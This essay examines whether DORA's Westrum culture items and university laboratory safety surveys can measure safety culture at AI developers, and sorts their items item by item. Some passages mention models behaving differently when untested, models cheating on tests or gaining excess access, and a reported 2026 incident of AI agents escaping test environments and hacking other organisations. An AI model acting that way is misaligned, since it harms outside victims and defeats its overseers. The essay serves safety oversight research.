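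Nicole Forsgren, who led the early research, listed further checks in slides for a 2016 conference talk. She and her team tested for common-method bias, compared early with late respondents, and looked at who abandoned the survey partway through. Comparing early and late respondents is a rough way to detect non-response bias. It assumes that people who answer late resemble those who never answer.

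This is more testing than most of the university laboratory surveys had. DORA calls the culture items "highly valid and reliable statistically", but its guide gives no alpha and doesn't state which year's respondents the claim is based on. A company that uses the items should calculate its own alpha, because items that correlate among software professionals in general may not correlate among its staff.

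### The delivery measures

The main outcome in DORA's research is software delivery performance. DORA has long built it from four measures:

- Lead time for changes is the time between an engineer committing code and that code running successfully in production.
- Deployment frequency is how often the organisation puts code into production or releases it to users.
- Change fail rate is the percentage of changes that degrade the service and need a remedy, such as a rollback.
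- Recovery time is how long it takes to restore the service after such a change.

The measures are designed to balance each other. A team could raise its deployment frequency by releasing carelessly, but its change fail rate would probably rise as well.

All four measures come from the same questionnaire as the culture statements. Respondents estimate the change fail rate as a percentage and choose a band for each of the other three. For lead time, the bands run from less than an hour to more than six months. A team that cuts its lead time from six days to two stays in the same band, "between one day and one week", so the survey would not register the improvement.

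Someone could check these answers against deployment logs, just as someone could check the answers to the laboratory surveys' questions about practice, but DORA doesn't check them. A respondent who rarely sees a deployment has to guess, and the guess may depend on how well the team seems to be doing overall.

DORA also asks much vaguer questions about organisational performance. Respondents rate how profitable their organisation is and how far it achieves its goals and delivers high-quality products. A junior engineer may have little idea whether the company is profitable.

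### What "predicts" means

DORA says that a generative culture "predicts" software delivery and organisational performance, using the word in its statistical sense rather than to mean a forecast. Each survey measures culture and delivery at the same time, and because recruitment is open, a new survey does not follow the same teams.

According to Forsgren's slides, her team used the word "predicts" only when the research followed people over time, used a randomised experiment, or had a design based on theory. The team's research was neither longitudinal nor experimental, so it relied on theory. Where there was no theory to test, the team reported only correlations. "Culture predicts delivery" here means that the researchers had a prior reason to expect the relationship in that direction, and that the data were consistent with it.

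The statistical method is structural equation modelling, which combines two kinds of equation. DX's *The science behind DORA*, a newsletter based on an interview with DORA's lead researcher, Derek DeBellis, shows that the later team used it too. One kind of equation connects each answer to the latent construct. If C is the respondent's unobserved perception of culture, then the answer to item i is

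xᵢ = λᵢC + eᵢ

where λᵢ, the loading, is how strongly the item reflects culture, and eᵢ is everything else that affects the answer. The six loadings can differ. A plain average, which DORA recommends to companies, ignores those differences, usually at little cost.

The other kind of equation connects the constructs to each other. In the simplest case, with delivery performance P,

P = βC + u

where β is the strength of the relationship and u is everything else that affects delivery. Researchers can add further constructs, such as automated testing, to see whether culture still matters once they allow for those.

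This method can reject some theories. If β were close to zero, it would be hard to argue that culture matters much for delivery. But the method can't show whether culture improves delivery or the reverse. If both constructs are standardized and the model contains nothing else, β is their correlation, so reversing the equation gives the same β and fits the data equally well.

That reversed theory is quite plausible, because a team can more easily treat failures as "opportunities to improve the system" when the failures are small and the team can undo them within the hour. DORA partly agrees, since its guide says that changing how people work changes the culture, and lists technical practices among the influences on culture. Influence may well run both ways, in which case a single survey can't show how much of the correlation comes from each direction.

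### How large the effects are

The most quoted numbers in *Accelerate* measure software delivery, not culture. Forsgren and colleagues sorted respondents to the 2017 survey into high, medium and low performers. Compared with low performers, high performers deployed code 46 times as often, had lead times 440 times shorter, recovered from downtime 170 times as fast and had a change fail rate one-fifth as high.

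These ratios are less informative than they look. The groups came from a statistical procedure that sorts people by their delivery measures, so large gaps on those measures partly result from the sorting. The ratios also depend on the survey's answer bands. High performers typically had lead times of less than an hour, and low performers between a week and a month. The midpoint of the second band is about 18 days, or roughly 440 hours.

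*Accelerate* draws on more than 23,000 responses over four years. Its diagrams include an arrow from Westrum's generative culture to delivery performance, but no number showing how strong the relationship is. The arrow means only that the relationship was statistically significant, and in a sample of thousands, even a very weak relationship can be significant.

According to DORA's 2021 report, people on generative teams where they felt included were half as likely to have burned out during the pandemic. This figure combines culture and inclusion, so we can't tell from it how much culture contributed on its own.

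DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2022* (2022) reports that high-trust, low-blame cultures were 1.6 times as likely as low-trust, high-blame ones to have above-average adoption of emerging security practices. If the two groups were the same size and half of all respondents had above-average adoption, that would mean about 62% of the high-trust group and 38% of the low-trust group. That is a real difference, but many low-trust organisations would still be ahead of many high-trust ones. Of DORA's headline results, this one is the closest to safety, because security practices protect against harm and have little to do with speed.

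DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps Report 2023* found 30% higher organisational performance with a generative culture. DORA measures organisational performance by asking people how well their organisation is doing, so this means higher ratings, not 30% more revenue or profit.

A percentage difference between ratings also depends on where the scale starts. On a scale from 1 to 7, a rise from 4 to 5.2 is 30%. If the same answers were numbered from 0 to 6, the rise would be from 3 to 4.2, or 40%. A correlation or a difference measured in standard deviations would avoid this problem and could be compared with the correlations between safety climate and injuries.

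The report's chapter on culture is titled "None of this works without investing in culture", which is a much stronger claim than 30% higher ratings can support. Westrum himself wrote that many organisations are effective without being generative, for instance because they have a brilliant algorithm or a charismatic leader.

### Who answers

DORA has no list of the world's software professionals from which to draw a random sample, so it recruits openly. According to *The Data for the Project*, a set of reader's notes on a chapter of *Accelerate*, the early surveys used snowball sampling, in which researchers start with mailing lists and social media and encourage participants to invite others. In July 2025, Harvey and Park invited readers of Google Cloud's blog to take that year's survey (*Get better at getting better*, 2025).

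People who follow DORA's work are more likely to see invitations to its surveys, and they already know what a good team is supposed to look like. The survey averages are therefore an unreliable description of the industry. If the mean culture score in a DORA survey is 5.2, a company that scores 4.9 can't conclude that it is below average among software companies.

DORA mainly studies relationships between answers, which biased recruitment usually distorts less than it distorts averages. The bias can still matter, though. Enthusiasts may take the survey because their teams have both a good culture and fast delivery, while others take it to complain about both. If people in between don't respond, the correlation will look stronger than it is.

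DORA's unit of analysis is the individual respondent, and most respondents have no identifiable teammates in the data. Its results show that people who describe their culture as generative also tend to describe their delivery as good, but not that a team's average score predicts how well the team delivers. A company that compared its teams' scores would be relying on that prediction.

### Critics and replies

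HackerNoon's *Bye Bye DORA* objects that the DORA team runs its surveys in-house and publishes reports but no raw data. The article contrasts this with the British Polling Council, whose members must release complete data tables within two working days of publishing a result. The complaint is fair, because outsiders could use the raw answers to calculate the alpha of the culture items, estimate the effect of culture on delivery in standard units, and see whether the item on messengers accounts for most of that effect.

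DZone's *More Harm Than Good?* criticises self-assessment instead. It cites polling for Engprax, a software auditing firm, in which 94% of engineers rated their own performance as average or better. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 94% can be average or better if "average" is a broad category. The poll also measured engineers' opinions of themselves, while DORA's delivery questions are about events such as deployments. The criticism applies more strongly to organisational performance, which DORA measures entirely through ratings.

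Forsgren and colleagues defend their sampling by saying that they wanted to understand organisations that actively develop and deliver software, not to take a census of technologists. This answers the complaint about averages, but a company still needs to ask whether it resembles the organisations where the participants worked.

*Accelerate* defends self-reports by arguing that automated data have faults too. It says one person can corrupt a system's logs, whereas many people would have to lie in the same way to distort a large survey. But common-method bias doesn't require anyone to lie, and a bigger sample won't remove it. The tests that Forsgren listed address this bias more directly, although they are better at detecting severe bias than at ruling out moderate bias.

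They also argue that a survey is the right way to measure culture because perceptions exist only in people's heads. This is a convincing reason to survey teams about culture, but it doesn't apply to software delivery. A stronger study would survey teams about culture, then use deployment records to measure their change fail rates over the next six months.

### Psychological safety as independent evidence

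Research on psychological safety, done outside DORA, offers a partial check on DORA's findings. Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a decision, without being humiliated or punished. It overlaps most with DORA's statements on messengers and failures, and doesn't cover the statements on shared responsibilities and collaboration between functions.

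Edmondson developed the standard scale for psychological safety. In her 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, members of psychologically safe teams did more to learn, for example by asking for feedback and discussing errors, and this learning was associated with better team performance. She used ratings from both team members and outsiders, which makes the result harder to attribute to the members' mood.

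Per Lenberg and Robert Feldt surveyed 217 people in 38 software teams at five organisations for *Psychological Safety and Norm Clarity in Software Engineering Teams* (2018). Psychological safety predicted how well people thought their team performed and how satisfied they were with their jobs. Norm clarity, meaning how well members understand what the team expects of them, was a stronger predictor of both. None of DORA's six statements covers it. Unclear expectations can be dangerous in a laboratory or an AI company even when everyone is friendly. The Texas Tech students, for example, did not know they had a strict limit.

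Adam Alami and colleagues studied software quality more directly in *The role of psychological safety in promoting software quality in agile teams* (2024). They interviewed 20 practitioners and then surveyed 423. People in psychologically safe teams described admitting mistakes and taking the initiative on quality problems, and past mistakes became reference points for later decisions. The interviews help explain how culture might improve the product, which DORA's models do not. But the survey relied on self-reports, as Lenberg and Feldt's did.

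DORA's guide cites a two-year study at Google, which found that high-performing teams need trust, psychological safety, meaningful work and clarity. It also cites DORA's own 2019 report, which found that psychological safety predicts delivery performance, organisational performance and productivity. Neither result is independent of Google, which now houses DORA.

The research supports the idea that people speak up more where they don't expect punishment, and that teams that speak up tend to work better. Most of the software studies share DORA's main weakness, so their agreement with DORA is weaker evidence than it would be if they had counted defects or outages.

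### From DevOps to AI

DORA has since turned to AI, and its 2024 annual report linked AI use to worse delivery. According to the *AI Impact Brief*'s summary, each 25% increase in AI adoption went with an estimated 1.5% fall in throughput (how much a team gets into production and how quickly) and a 7.2% fall in stability. The brief quotes the engineering researcher Laura Tacho, who attributes the risk to larger batches of changes, not bad code.

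In 2025 the report changed its name from *State of DevOps* to *State of AI-assisted Software Development*, which the analyst firm RedMonk (2025) considers a change of scope as well as branding. *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) describes a sample of nearly 5,000 technology professionals and more than 100 hours of qualitative data. This time AI use was associated with higher throughput, but often with lower stability too, as Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, wrote in *DORA 2025* (2025). Harvey told TechTarget that he wasn't surprised throughput improved first, because there is always pressure to move faster.

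DORA's finding on AI and throughput reversed within a year, which shows that a relationship found in one survey may not last. The reversal could have several causes, since AI tools had improved, the people using them had more practice, and the sample was new. The findings on culture are older than those on AI and have recurred more often, but they come from a time when people wrote nearly all the code.

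The 2025 research also listed seven capabilities that amplify the benefits of AI: a clear policy on AI, healthy data systems, internal data that AI tools can use, strong version control, small batches of work, a focus on users, and good internal platforms. The list does not include the Westrum score.

This is not evidence that culture has stopped mattering. A capability amplifies AI if the benefits of AI are greater where the capability is stronger. A culture that helped every team equally, whether or not the team used AI, would not meet that definition. More importantly, DORA seems not to have tested culture. The culture items are missing from DORA's *Survey Questions* for the 2025 report, which lists the questions used in the published analysis, and from the 2024 list. DORA could have asked the items and left them out of the analysis, but either way these two reports provide no new evidence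 about them.

In 2025 DORA used a set of questions on "learning culture" where it might have used the Westrum items. They cover how clear the team's goals are, how often the team analyses its performance, and whether it changes its plans in response to a bad metric. One question is about how far the team encourages or discourages curiosity and asking questions. None of them covers what happens to someone who brings bad news, the subject on which the Westrum items were most relevant to safety.

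DORA has also changed other parts of the questionnaire. In 2024 it measured burnout with statements such as "I feel burned out from my work". In 2025 it asked to what extent people had felt burned out in the last three months. It also now groups recovery time with lead time and deployment frequency under throughput, and measures instability by the change fail rate and the share of deployments that were unplanned fixes for bugs. A company that compares its delivery scores with older reports needs to check which grouping those reports used.

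DORA has not published an annual report for 2026. In December 2025 it was still telling people to wait for a 2026 survey. By September 2026, according to Alex Circei's *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (2026), it had announced that it would not run a survey or publish an annual report that year, because it wanted to do more qualitative and observational research and to move faster than a yearly cycle allows. Circei runs Waydev, which sells engineering analytics, so he has an interest in persuading companies to measure for themselves. He thinks the decision was more right than wrong, partly because surveys measure only people's perceptions of how much AI helps them.

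DORA has continued to publish. DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) discusses a report from May on the financial return from AI. DORA's institutional future is less clear, since a November 2026 issue of the API Changelog newsletter, by Coelho, had "Google Leaving DORA" in its title. The six statements are still easy to use without DORA, but a company that adopts them now has no current annual survey to compare itself with and will have to compare its scores with its own earlier ones.

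## Sorting the items: which can be borrowed

The university surveys and DORA's scale give a survey designer well over a hundred items to choose from. A few would work at an AI developer almost word for word, and a few, such as those on goggles, would not work at all. The items that are hard to sort make sense at an AI developer but measure something different there. For example, someone who trains AI models can easily answer "Is your laboratory safe?", but will probably say yes based on the building's physical safety, such as its fire exits, rather than the safety of the models.

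Five questions help to catch such items:

- Who would be harmed?
- Can the respondent see the hazard?
- Can the failure be undone?
- Does the respondent's group control the decision?
- Could a dangerous organisation score well on the item?

The verdicts in this section come from applying these questions to 16 items. They are judgements based on reasoning rather than testing, and answers from staff could overturn any of them.

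### What the questions catch

Laboratory items are usually written for respondents who are themselves in danger, but most of the people an AI model could hurt will not be surveyed. Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes have the same problem, since an escaped pathogen can infect people outside the building. An international working group on biosafety and biosecurity culture (2020) drafted a survey for these laboratories, and many of its items mention the "unintentional and/or intentional release" of biological agents. Respondents rate, for example, whether leaders regularly talk to them about that risk, and whether they would report a colleague whose unusual behaviour increased it. The survey is only a working draft, but it is a better model than the chemistry surveys for asking about harm to people outside the organisation.

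People also can't report on a hazard they don't recognise. The National Research Council noted that many biologists feel their experiments are free of chemical hazards, perhaps because they work mostly with water-based solutions. Some of them skip safety glasses and lab coats even when using hazardous reagents.

Keiser and Payne asked respondents the same nine safety climate items twice, once in general wording and once with lists of things found in their own kind of laboratory. Among the 61 people in computer laboratories, the correlation between climate and reported injuries was −.30 with the general wording and −.53 with the lists. The lists made little difference in chemical and biological laboratories. Keiser and Payne suggest that people in computer laboratories are unsure what counts as a risk there, while people in more dangerous laboratories already know.

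Sixty-one people with few injuries among them provide little evidence, but the computer laboratory is the closest of the study's five laboratory types to an AI developer. Borrowed items can also have little relevance to AI developers. For example, the equipment listed for human-subjects and computer laboratories included extension cords, stepladders and microwaves.

A survey item about whether anyone reads the logs will get a better-informed answer than one about how well the model behaves, because an AI researcher can see the first but may have no way of seeing that a model behaves differently when nobody is testing it.

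Whether anyone can undo a failure matters most for DORA's items. Large internet companies use site reliability engineering to keep their services running. Its main tool is the error budget, an agreed amount of downtime that a service may use up before new launches have to wait. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, point out that this discipline accepts "the right amount" of failure, while safety engineering tries to avoid defined losses entirely. An AI developer needs both approaches, because engineers can restore the old version of a chat application if a new one crashes, but nobody can recover every copy of a stolen model.

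The question about control arises because university laboratories and AI developers differ in who makes decisions. A principal investigator decides most of what happens in a laboratory, so an item about the principal investigator covers most of the decisions that matter. At an AI developer, an executive may release a model even if the team leader is careful. Two DORA items outside the Westrum set would help here. Respondents rate whether a senior manager must approve all significant changes, and whether an external body, such as a change approval board, must approve changes to production. These aren't culture items, but a survey designer would learn from the answers whether a group knows how the company makes decisions before asking the group to judge them.

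### High scores before an accident

A squadron of the Royal Netherlands Air Force shows why it is worth asking how a dangerous organisation would score. *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022) describes a survey that 31 of the squadron's 76 members completed in 2013. The survey used a five-step ladder of safety cultures that the researcher Hudson had developed from Westrum's three types. For each of 28 topics, respondents chose which of five descriptions best fitted their squadron. On each of the four topics about openness, at least half chose a description from the top two steps.

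A few weeks later, one of the squadron's helicopters hit a light post with its rotor while taxiing. The co-pilot had noticed the post but decided not to mention it because it seemed far enough away. The crew had also disagreed with the marshaller, the person on the ground directing them, about where to park. He left, visibly irritated, and they carried on without him.

Antonsen's *Assessing safety culture* similarly compared a 2003 survey on Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas installation, with two investigations of a very serious incident there in 2004. According to Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues, the survey gave the opposite picture to the one that emerged after the incident.

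The two cases show that an organisation can score well shortly before a serious failure. They can't show that good scores predict accidents, despite the title of the helicopter paper. Both studies began with an accident, so a squadron that scored well and then had no accident would not have been included. Investigators also know the outcome, which can make ordinary decisions look careless.

When asked what happens after someone writes a safety report, 39% of the squadron's respondents chose the answer that nothing changes, making it the most common choice. The investigation found that a similar taxiing accident had happened three years earlier. So a question about a concrete consequence revealed a weakness that the questions about openness had missed.

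### The verdicts

The table uses four verdicts. "Keep" means the item can be used as it is or with a noun changed. "Reword" means the subject applies to AI developers, but the wording refers to the wrong hazard, person or decision. "Drop" means the item is about something AI developers don't have. "Can mislead" means a reckless company could score as well as a careful one, or better, so a high score is no reassurance, though a low one may still be worth knowing about.

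Most of the laboratory items come from the University of Maryland's *Research Safety Results by Expectation* (2021), which lists about two dozen. The table shortens one of the Maryland items. The items on near misses and on whether the laboratory is safe paraphrase questions from the University of Cincinnati. "PI" stands for principal investigator.

| Item | Set | Main reason | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
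| Information is actively sought | Westrum | Staff can see whether it happens, and it helps before anything fails | Keep |
| Messengers are not punished when they deliver news of failures or other bad news | Westrum | Fear of punishment suppresses warnings about any hazard | Keep |
| Responsibilities are shared | Westrum | It can conflict with having a named person approve a release | Reword |
| Cross-functional collaboration is encouraged and rewarded | Westrum | The functions that collaborate may not include safety | Reword |
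| Failures are treated primarily as opportunities to improve the system | Westrum | It presupposes failures that one survives | Reword |
| New ideas are welcomed | Westrum | Agreement may be strongest where caution is weakest | Can mislead |
| Documented hazard identification and risk assessments are performed for all new experimental procedures | Laboratory | A model's hazards may appear only after work has begun | Reword |
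| Prior approval is required for new hazardous materials or experimental procedures in my lab | Laboratory | The approver may want the work to go ahead | Reword |
| Training on handling specific hazardous materials is provided in my lab | Laboratory | It names the wrong hazards | Reword |
| My laboratory documents near misses | Laboratory | Staff may not know what counts as a near miss | Reword |
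| I feel comfortable reporting safety issues even if it costs money or delays research | Laboratory | It names the price of speaking up | Keep |
| PI prioritizes safety over research results | Laboratory | A team leader may not control the important decisions | Reword |
| PI omits safety rules/regulations considered less important | Laboratory | Staff can see the behaviour, but the item names the wrong person | Reword |
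| PI has established clear rules/restrictions for working alone in the lab | Laboratory | The danger is an unwatched model, not an unaccompanied person | Reword |
| I wear the required protective equipment when I am working in the lab | Laboratory | It has no direct counterpart | Drop |
| My laboratory is safe | Laboratory | It is about the respondent's own safety | Can mislead |

Only one item in the table is marked "drop", because the table leaves out most of the items that obviously don't fit, such as Maryland's items on long trousers and closed-toe shoes.

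### Items about information and bad news

"Information is actively sought" does well on all five questions. The item applies regardless of who would be harmed, people can see whether their colleagues look for problems, and the looking happens before any failure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a set of proposals for outside assessment of AI companies, similarly recommends that auditors judge whether a company's culture actively seeks out hidden flaws before they cause incidents, as well as whether the company has safety policies.

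The item doesn't specify what the information is about. A company racing its competitors will eagerly seek out benchmark scores, and its staff could agree with the statement for that reason alone. This is a good reason to add other items, but not to drop this one, because a team that doesn't look for information at all is unlikely to look for dangers.

The messengers item is worth borrowing because companies' promises about reporting are otherwise hard to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI's safety framework 75% for "speak-up culture", largely because the framework lets employees report noncompliance anonymously and includes a promise to protect them from retaliation. That score rates a written document, and the promise would deserve a much lower one if xAI's engineers disagreed that messengers go unpunished.

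The same review gave xAI 50% for risk culture and credited the framework for mentioning employee surveys. But that survey collects employees' forecasts of AI progress, such as future benchmark results, so running it regularly wouldn't tell the company how it treats bad news.

A team where nothing has gone wrong could score well on DORA's messengers item without ever having had to report a failure. Maryland's item about feeling comfortable reporting safety issues "even if it costs money or delays research" is harder to agree with lightly, because it mentions what may happen as a result of reporting. A student quoted by the National Research Council described the pressure in university laboratories as "time is thesis". Delay is just as unwelcome to a team with a release date, so the item would work there with hardly any change.

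### Failure, novelty and responsibility

The item "Failures are treated primarily as opportunities to improve the system" is good advice for anyone whose failures are small. DORA's guide encourages managers to make it safe for people to "take smart risks and fail", but if a team applied that approach to a model that could help someone make a weapon, the first failure might be a catastrophe. The people most likely to give the item a 7 may include those who think releasing a model is the best way to find out whether it is dangerous.

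The item is still worth keeping. Most failures at an AI developer are recoverable, including many that matter for safety, such as a model that cheats on a test or gets more computer access than it should. Companies that ignore such failures, or punish people for them, will learn less about the failures they can't recover from. The item should therefore be reworded so that it clearly covers near misses and contained failures. Maryland has a similar item, which describes safety mistakes as "an opportunity to learn rather than to find fault or blame" and so at least makes clear that the alternative to learning is blame.

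A company has to learn about failures that nobody could recover from without experiencing one. Kroll and colleagues recommend the premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and lists possible reasons. This makes it acceptable to voice doubts that people might otherwise keep to themselves. A company could be excellent at premortems without its answers to DORA's failures item showing it.

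"New ideas are welcomed" has a more basic problem, which is that a high score is ambiguous. A low score is a bad sign, because pathological organisations in Westrum's typology crush novelty, and an organisation that suppresses new ideas will probably suppress new concerns too. But a high score could come from a company that takes its researchers' warnings seriously or from one that lets anybody try anything. The latter can be unsafe at an AI developer, where new ideas include giving a model access to more of the company's systems and skipping an evaluation that slows everyone down.

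Restricting the "new ideas" item to ideas about safety would make it measure attention to safety instead of openness to novelty. The item on failures is more suitable for borrowing because it would still measure learning from failure if it were restricted to near misses.

The helicopter squadron is a similar case. Its members rated the organisation highly for empowering them to make safety decisions, and the accident investigation agreed with them on this point. The crew used that freedom when they chose a different parking place and carried on without the marshaller. They made both decisions with safety in mind, and the rules allowed them to park without him. So a quality at the top of the ladder was present in the accident and may have contributed to it.

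"Responsibilities are shared" can mean that everyone feels responsible for noticing problems, or that no particular person has to decide. DORA's guide uses the first sense, which is desirable, when it calls quality, reliability and security everyone's job. The second contributed to the problems at Texas Tech, where no single person or office was accountable for keeping the chemical safety plan up to date and enforcing it. The National Research Council adds that researchers who manage projects are often unaware that they are the ones responsible for safety.

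Suppose an AI developer requires one named executive to approve each release and explain the decision in writing. An engineer there could truthfully disagree that responsibilities are shared, which would lower the company's score because of a sensible safeguard. Kroll and colleagues describe site reliability engineering as spreading a safety culture among engineers and managers while clearly defining who is accountable for how much risk to accept. Leaders can often override the error budget, but the consequences are deliberately onerous and include a written review. An AI developer's survey therefore needs separate items on responsibility for noticing problems and responsibility for making decisions.

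The item on cross-functional collaboration is simpler to adapt. DORA suggests teams that bring together business analysts, developers, quality engineers, operations staff and security staff. At an AI developer, researchers and product managers might work together well but tell the safety team about a launch only the day before. Naming the safety team in the item would address this problem.

### What the laboratory items need

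Risk assessment before an experiment is the laboratory practice with the clearest counterpart in AI development. The National Research Council wants researchers to identify hazards, and to reduce or eliminate the risks, before starting any laboratory work. An AI developer can do the same before a training run. But a chemist can usually look up what a known compound does, while a model may acquire a dangerous ability partway through training. The full Maryland item includes a second assessment "when hazards change", which is more important for AI than the first.

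The word "documented" also needs care. Kroll and colleagues write that risk documents can support good decisions but can also become "expensive but meaningless rituals", a phrase they take from the sociologist Michael Power. A company that fills in a form before every run would score perfectly on the Maryland item even if the forms had never changed a run. A survey could just as easily ask whether an assessment has changed a plan, which is harder to fake.

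The item on prior approval has the same weakness, and it should also make clear whether the approver is independent of the project. In a laboratory, the approver is normally the principal investigator, who knows the chemistry but also wants the results. At an AI developer, approval by a manager whose bonus depends on the launch is a weak safeguard.

Hazard-specific training is worth keeping as a survey topic because the 2012 survey showed that people may call their training sufficient when it hasn't covered the hazards they work with. The AI version has to name the hazards, since Keiser and Payne's computer laboratory results suggest that people need to be reminded of them. Otherwise, staff may answer with their annual course on phishing emails in mind.

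Near misses are harder to recognise in AI than in chemistry. *From Survey to Action* cites an incident reporting system for chemistry, chemical engineering and materials science in which the most common incidents were spills and fires, which are obvious when they happen. If an AI agent obtains internet access it should not have but doesn't use it, the only trace may be a line in a log. Kroll and colleagues note that the most reliable organisations treat near misses as information about the state of the whole system, but that requires someone to see them. A team with no monitoring has nothing to document, so it might truthfully answer that it documents every near miss it knows about.

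The reporting system also accepted anonymous reports from both observers and the people involved. An AI developer's survey item should likewise cover observers, because the person who spots something odd in a log often isn't the one who started the run.

Items about leaders' commitment should name whoever makes the decision in question, even if respondents then know less about the person they are rating. "PI prioritizes safety over research results" works in a laboratory because the principal investigator sets the priorities and owns the results. At an AI developer, replacing "PI" with "my manager" could produce high ratings for team leaders who have no say in releases. Maryland's item about a leader who "omits safety rules/regulations considered less important" has an advantage over the item on priorities because it describes behaviour that people can witness, while "prioritizes" leaves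 them to guess at the leader's motives.

The item on working alone is the most distant analogy that still seems worth borrowing. In the 2012 survey, about two-thirds of researchers said that people worked alone in their laboratory at least several times a week, according to Scientific American. This is dangerous in chemistry because nobody is there to help after an accident, a danger that a programmer alone in an office doesn't face. The counterpart at an AI developer is a training run that nobody watches, because nobody would notice a problem and stop the run. One person at home with a working alarm and the authority to halt the run may be enough, even if nobody in the office is watching it. The item would have to change so much that a stricter judge might drop it and write a new one.

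Protective equipment has no direct counterpart at AI developers. A sandbox, the isolated computing environment in which developers test models, differs from goggles because it protects people other than its user. It is more like what the National Research Council calls an engineering control, which removes a hazard or puts a barrier around it and works whether or not people remember to use it. Turning a question about wearing goggles into one about using sandboxes would therefore mix up two kinds of protection. Technical tests are the way to find out whether a sandbox works.

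Almost everyone at Cincinnati agreed with the remaining statement, "My laboratory is safe", so it was already a poor item there. It would be worse at an AI developer, because office workers face very little risk themselves and would be right to agree. The score would be excellent whether or not the company's models were harmless. Changing the statement to "Our models are safe for the public" would shift the focus to the people at risk, but most staff can't observe whether it's true.

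### The case for borrowing more freely

One could reasonably argue that this sorting is unnecessary because information flow matters whatever the hazard is. Westrum developed his theory from aviation and medicine, and DORA found the same kind of culture useful in software, although aircraft crashes and website outages have little in common. If people pass on what they know, an organisation can deal with dangers that no survey designer thought of, which items tailored to known hazards can't cover.

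Some research supports using general safety items. Hutchinson, Andel and Spector (2018), in *Digging deeper into the shared variance among safety-related climates*, developed a ten-item measure of general safety climate. Its relationships with workplace hazards and employee outcomes were no weaker than those of measures for particular kinds of safety. Hutchinson and colleagues recommend the general measure unless a researcher is interested in only one kind.

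Jiang, Lavaysse and Probst (2018), in *Safety climate and safety outcomes*, combined 120 samples covering about 81,000 people to compare general scales with industry-specific ones, and found neither kind consistently better. The industry-specific scales correlated more strongly with safe behaviour (.53 against .47), while the general scales correlated much more strongly with errors, near misses and other adverse events (−.32 against −.09). For accidents and injuries, the two kinds did not differ significantly once the analysis allowed for how risky the industry was and when the researchers had measured the accidents.

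These comparisons are less precise than they look. The result for adverse events rests on only 22 samples, and Jiang and colleagues counted a scale as industry-specific if it contained any reference to the industry. A scale that mentioned "your health care setting" therefore went into the same group as one about washing hands after each patient. Still, the meta-analysis gives no reason to think that specific wording is always worth the effort.

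Standard wording also lets organisations compare their scores, and a company that keeps its items unchanged can track its own scores from year to year. Jiang and colleagues point out that industry-specific scales usually have unknown reliability and validity, because few organisations have the resources to develop and test them properly. An AI developer that rewrites ten items can no longer rely on whatever evidence there was that the originals were reliable and valid.

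This is a good reason to include general items, but a weaker reason to rely on them. The "general" items in research on general scales are still about safety, such as the widely used "Safety is given a high priority by management". None of DORA's six statements mentions safety, so the evidence for those scales doesn't carry over to them. The meta-analysis also covered industries ranging from construction and mining to hospitals, with no separate category for software.

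The argument from information flow also leaves out how people decide what to pass on. The helicopter's co-pilot was in a crew that worked well together, and nothing in the published findings suggests that he was afraid to speak. He said nothing because he didn't think the light post was a danger. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues say they can't tell whether the crew lacked openness or saw no need to talk. If they saw no need to talk, a perfect score for openness would not have prevented the damage to the rotor. Some items have to name the hazards, because good information flow can help only once people recognise a hazard.

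Standard wording does not guarantee a fair comparison either. A simple model of how someone answers an item is

x = τ + λC + e

where x is the answer, C is the climate as the person perceives it, λ is how strongly the answer follows C, e is everything else that affects this particular answer, and τ is the starting point, the average answer when C is zero. Two groups can have the same λ and a different τ. Suppose that τ is 3.8 in one company and 4.1 in another. If the climate in both is identical, their average scores will still differ by 0.3, and the second company will look safer than the first.

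Keiser and Payne found this pattern when they tested their general items across the five kinds of laboratory. The items followed climate about equally strongly in all five, but the starting points differed. Forcing the starting points to be equal made the statistical fit only a little worse, so the differences may have been small. But these laboratories all belonged to one university, and an AI developer and an online retailer have less in common. The gaps between companies that managers discuss are often small too, so even small differences in starting points could distort the comparison.

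Comparisons between AI developers, or within one company over time, are safer because the respondents do similar work and are more likely to read the items the same way. A company that wants such comparisons can ask all six Westrum items in their original wording, as a separate block, and treat the result as a score for information culture, not safety. The reworded items can go elsewhere in the questionnaire. This adds six questions and a little repetition, since people will answer two similar items about failure.

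If a survey has room for only one version of an item, it should use the reworded one. A company running its first survey has no earlier scores to compare with, and DORA's annual survey is on hold. AI developers could also agree on a common set of reworded items, which would let them compare scores without asking about the wrong hazards.

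## Hazards that neither survey covers, and items for them

Rewording an item works if the hazard at an AI developer resembles something in a laboratory or a software team. Six hazards of frontier AI development have no close equivalent in either:

- harm to people outside the company
- models that behave well in tests and differently elsewhere
- danger during training or internal deployment
- release of model weights that nobody can recall
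- competitive pressure on a few executives
- work by AI agents that no employee did or read

A company could handle all six hazards badly and still score well on the borrowed items, so a survey needs new items too. The drafts in this section are untested. They ask about specific practices and how people expect others to react, because such questions worked better in the laboratory surveys than general questions about danger. The answer options for items about past events are "yes", "no" and "don't know". The other items use the five-point agreement scale plus a "don't know" option.

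### Harm to people outside the company

An AI agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser. In the summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). One victim was Hugging Face, although OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says nobody had instructed the agents to target it. The European Commission has asked both companies for details, including whether the breaches affected any organisation in the EU, and is reportedly preparing formal investigations.

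Neither template covers harm to these victims, such as a break-in at another company. University surveys cover injuries to respondents and the people around them, and DORA's delivery measures, such as change fail rate, count failures in the company's own service.

The nearest precedents, such as the draft biosafety survey's items on releases of biological agents, come from research that can harm the public. But microbiologists also have a selfish reason to take such releases seriously, because an escaped pathogen may well infect laboratory staff first. AI researchers face no such danger when an AI agent enters another company's servers, so an AI developer can't rely on its staff's concern for their own safety to keep them alert.

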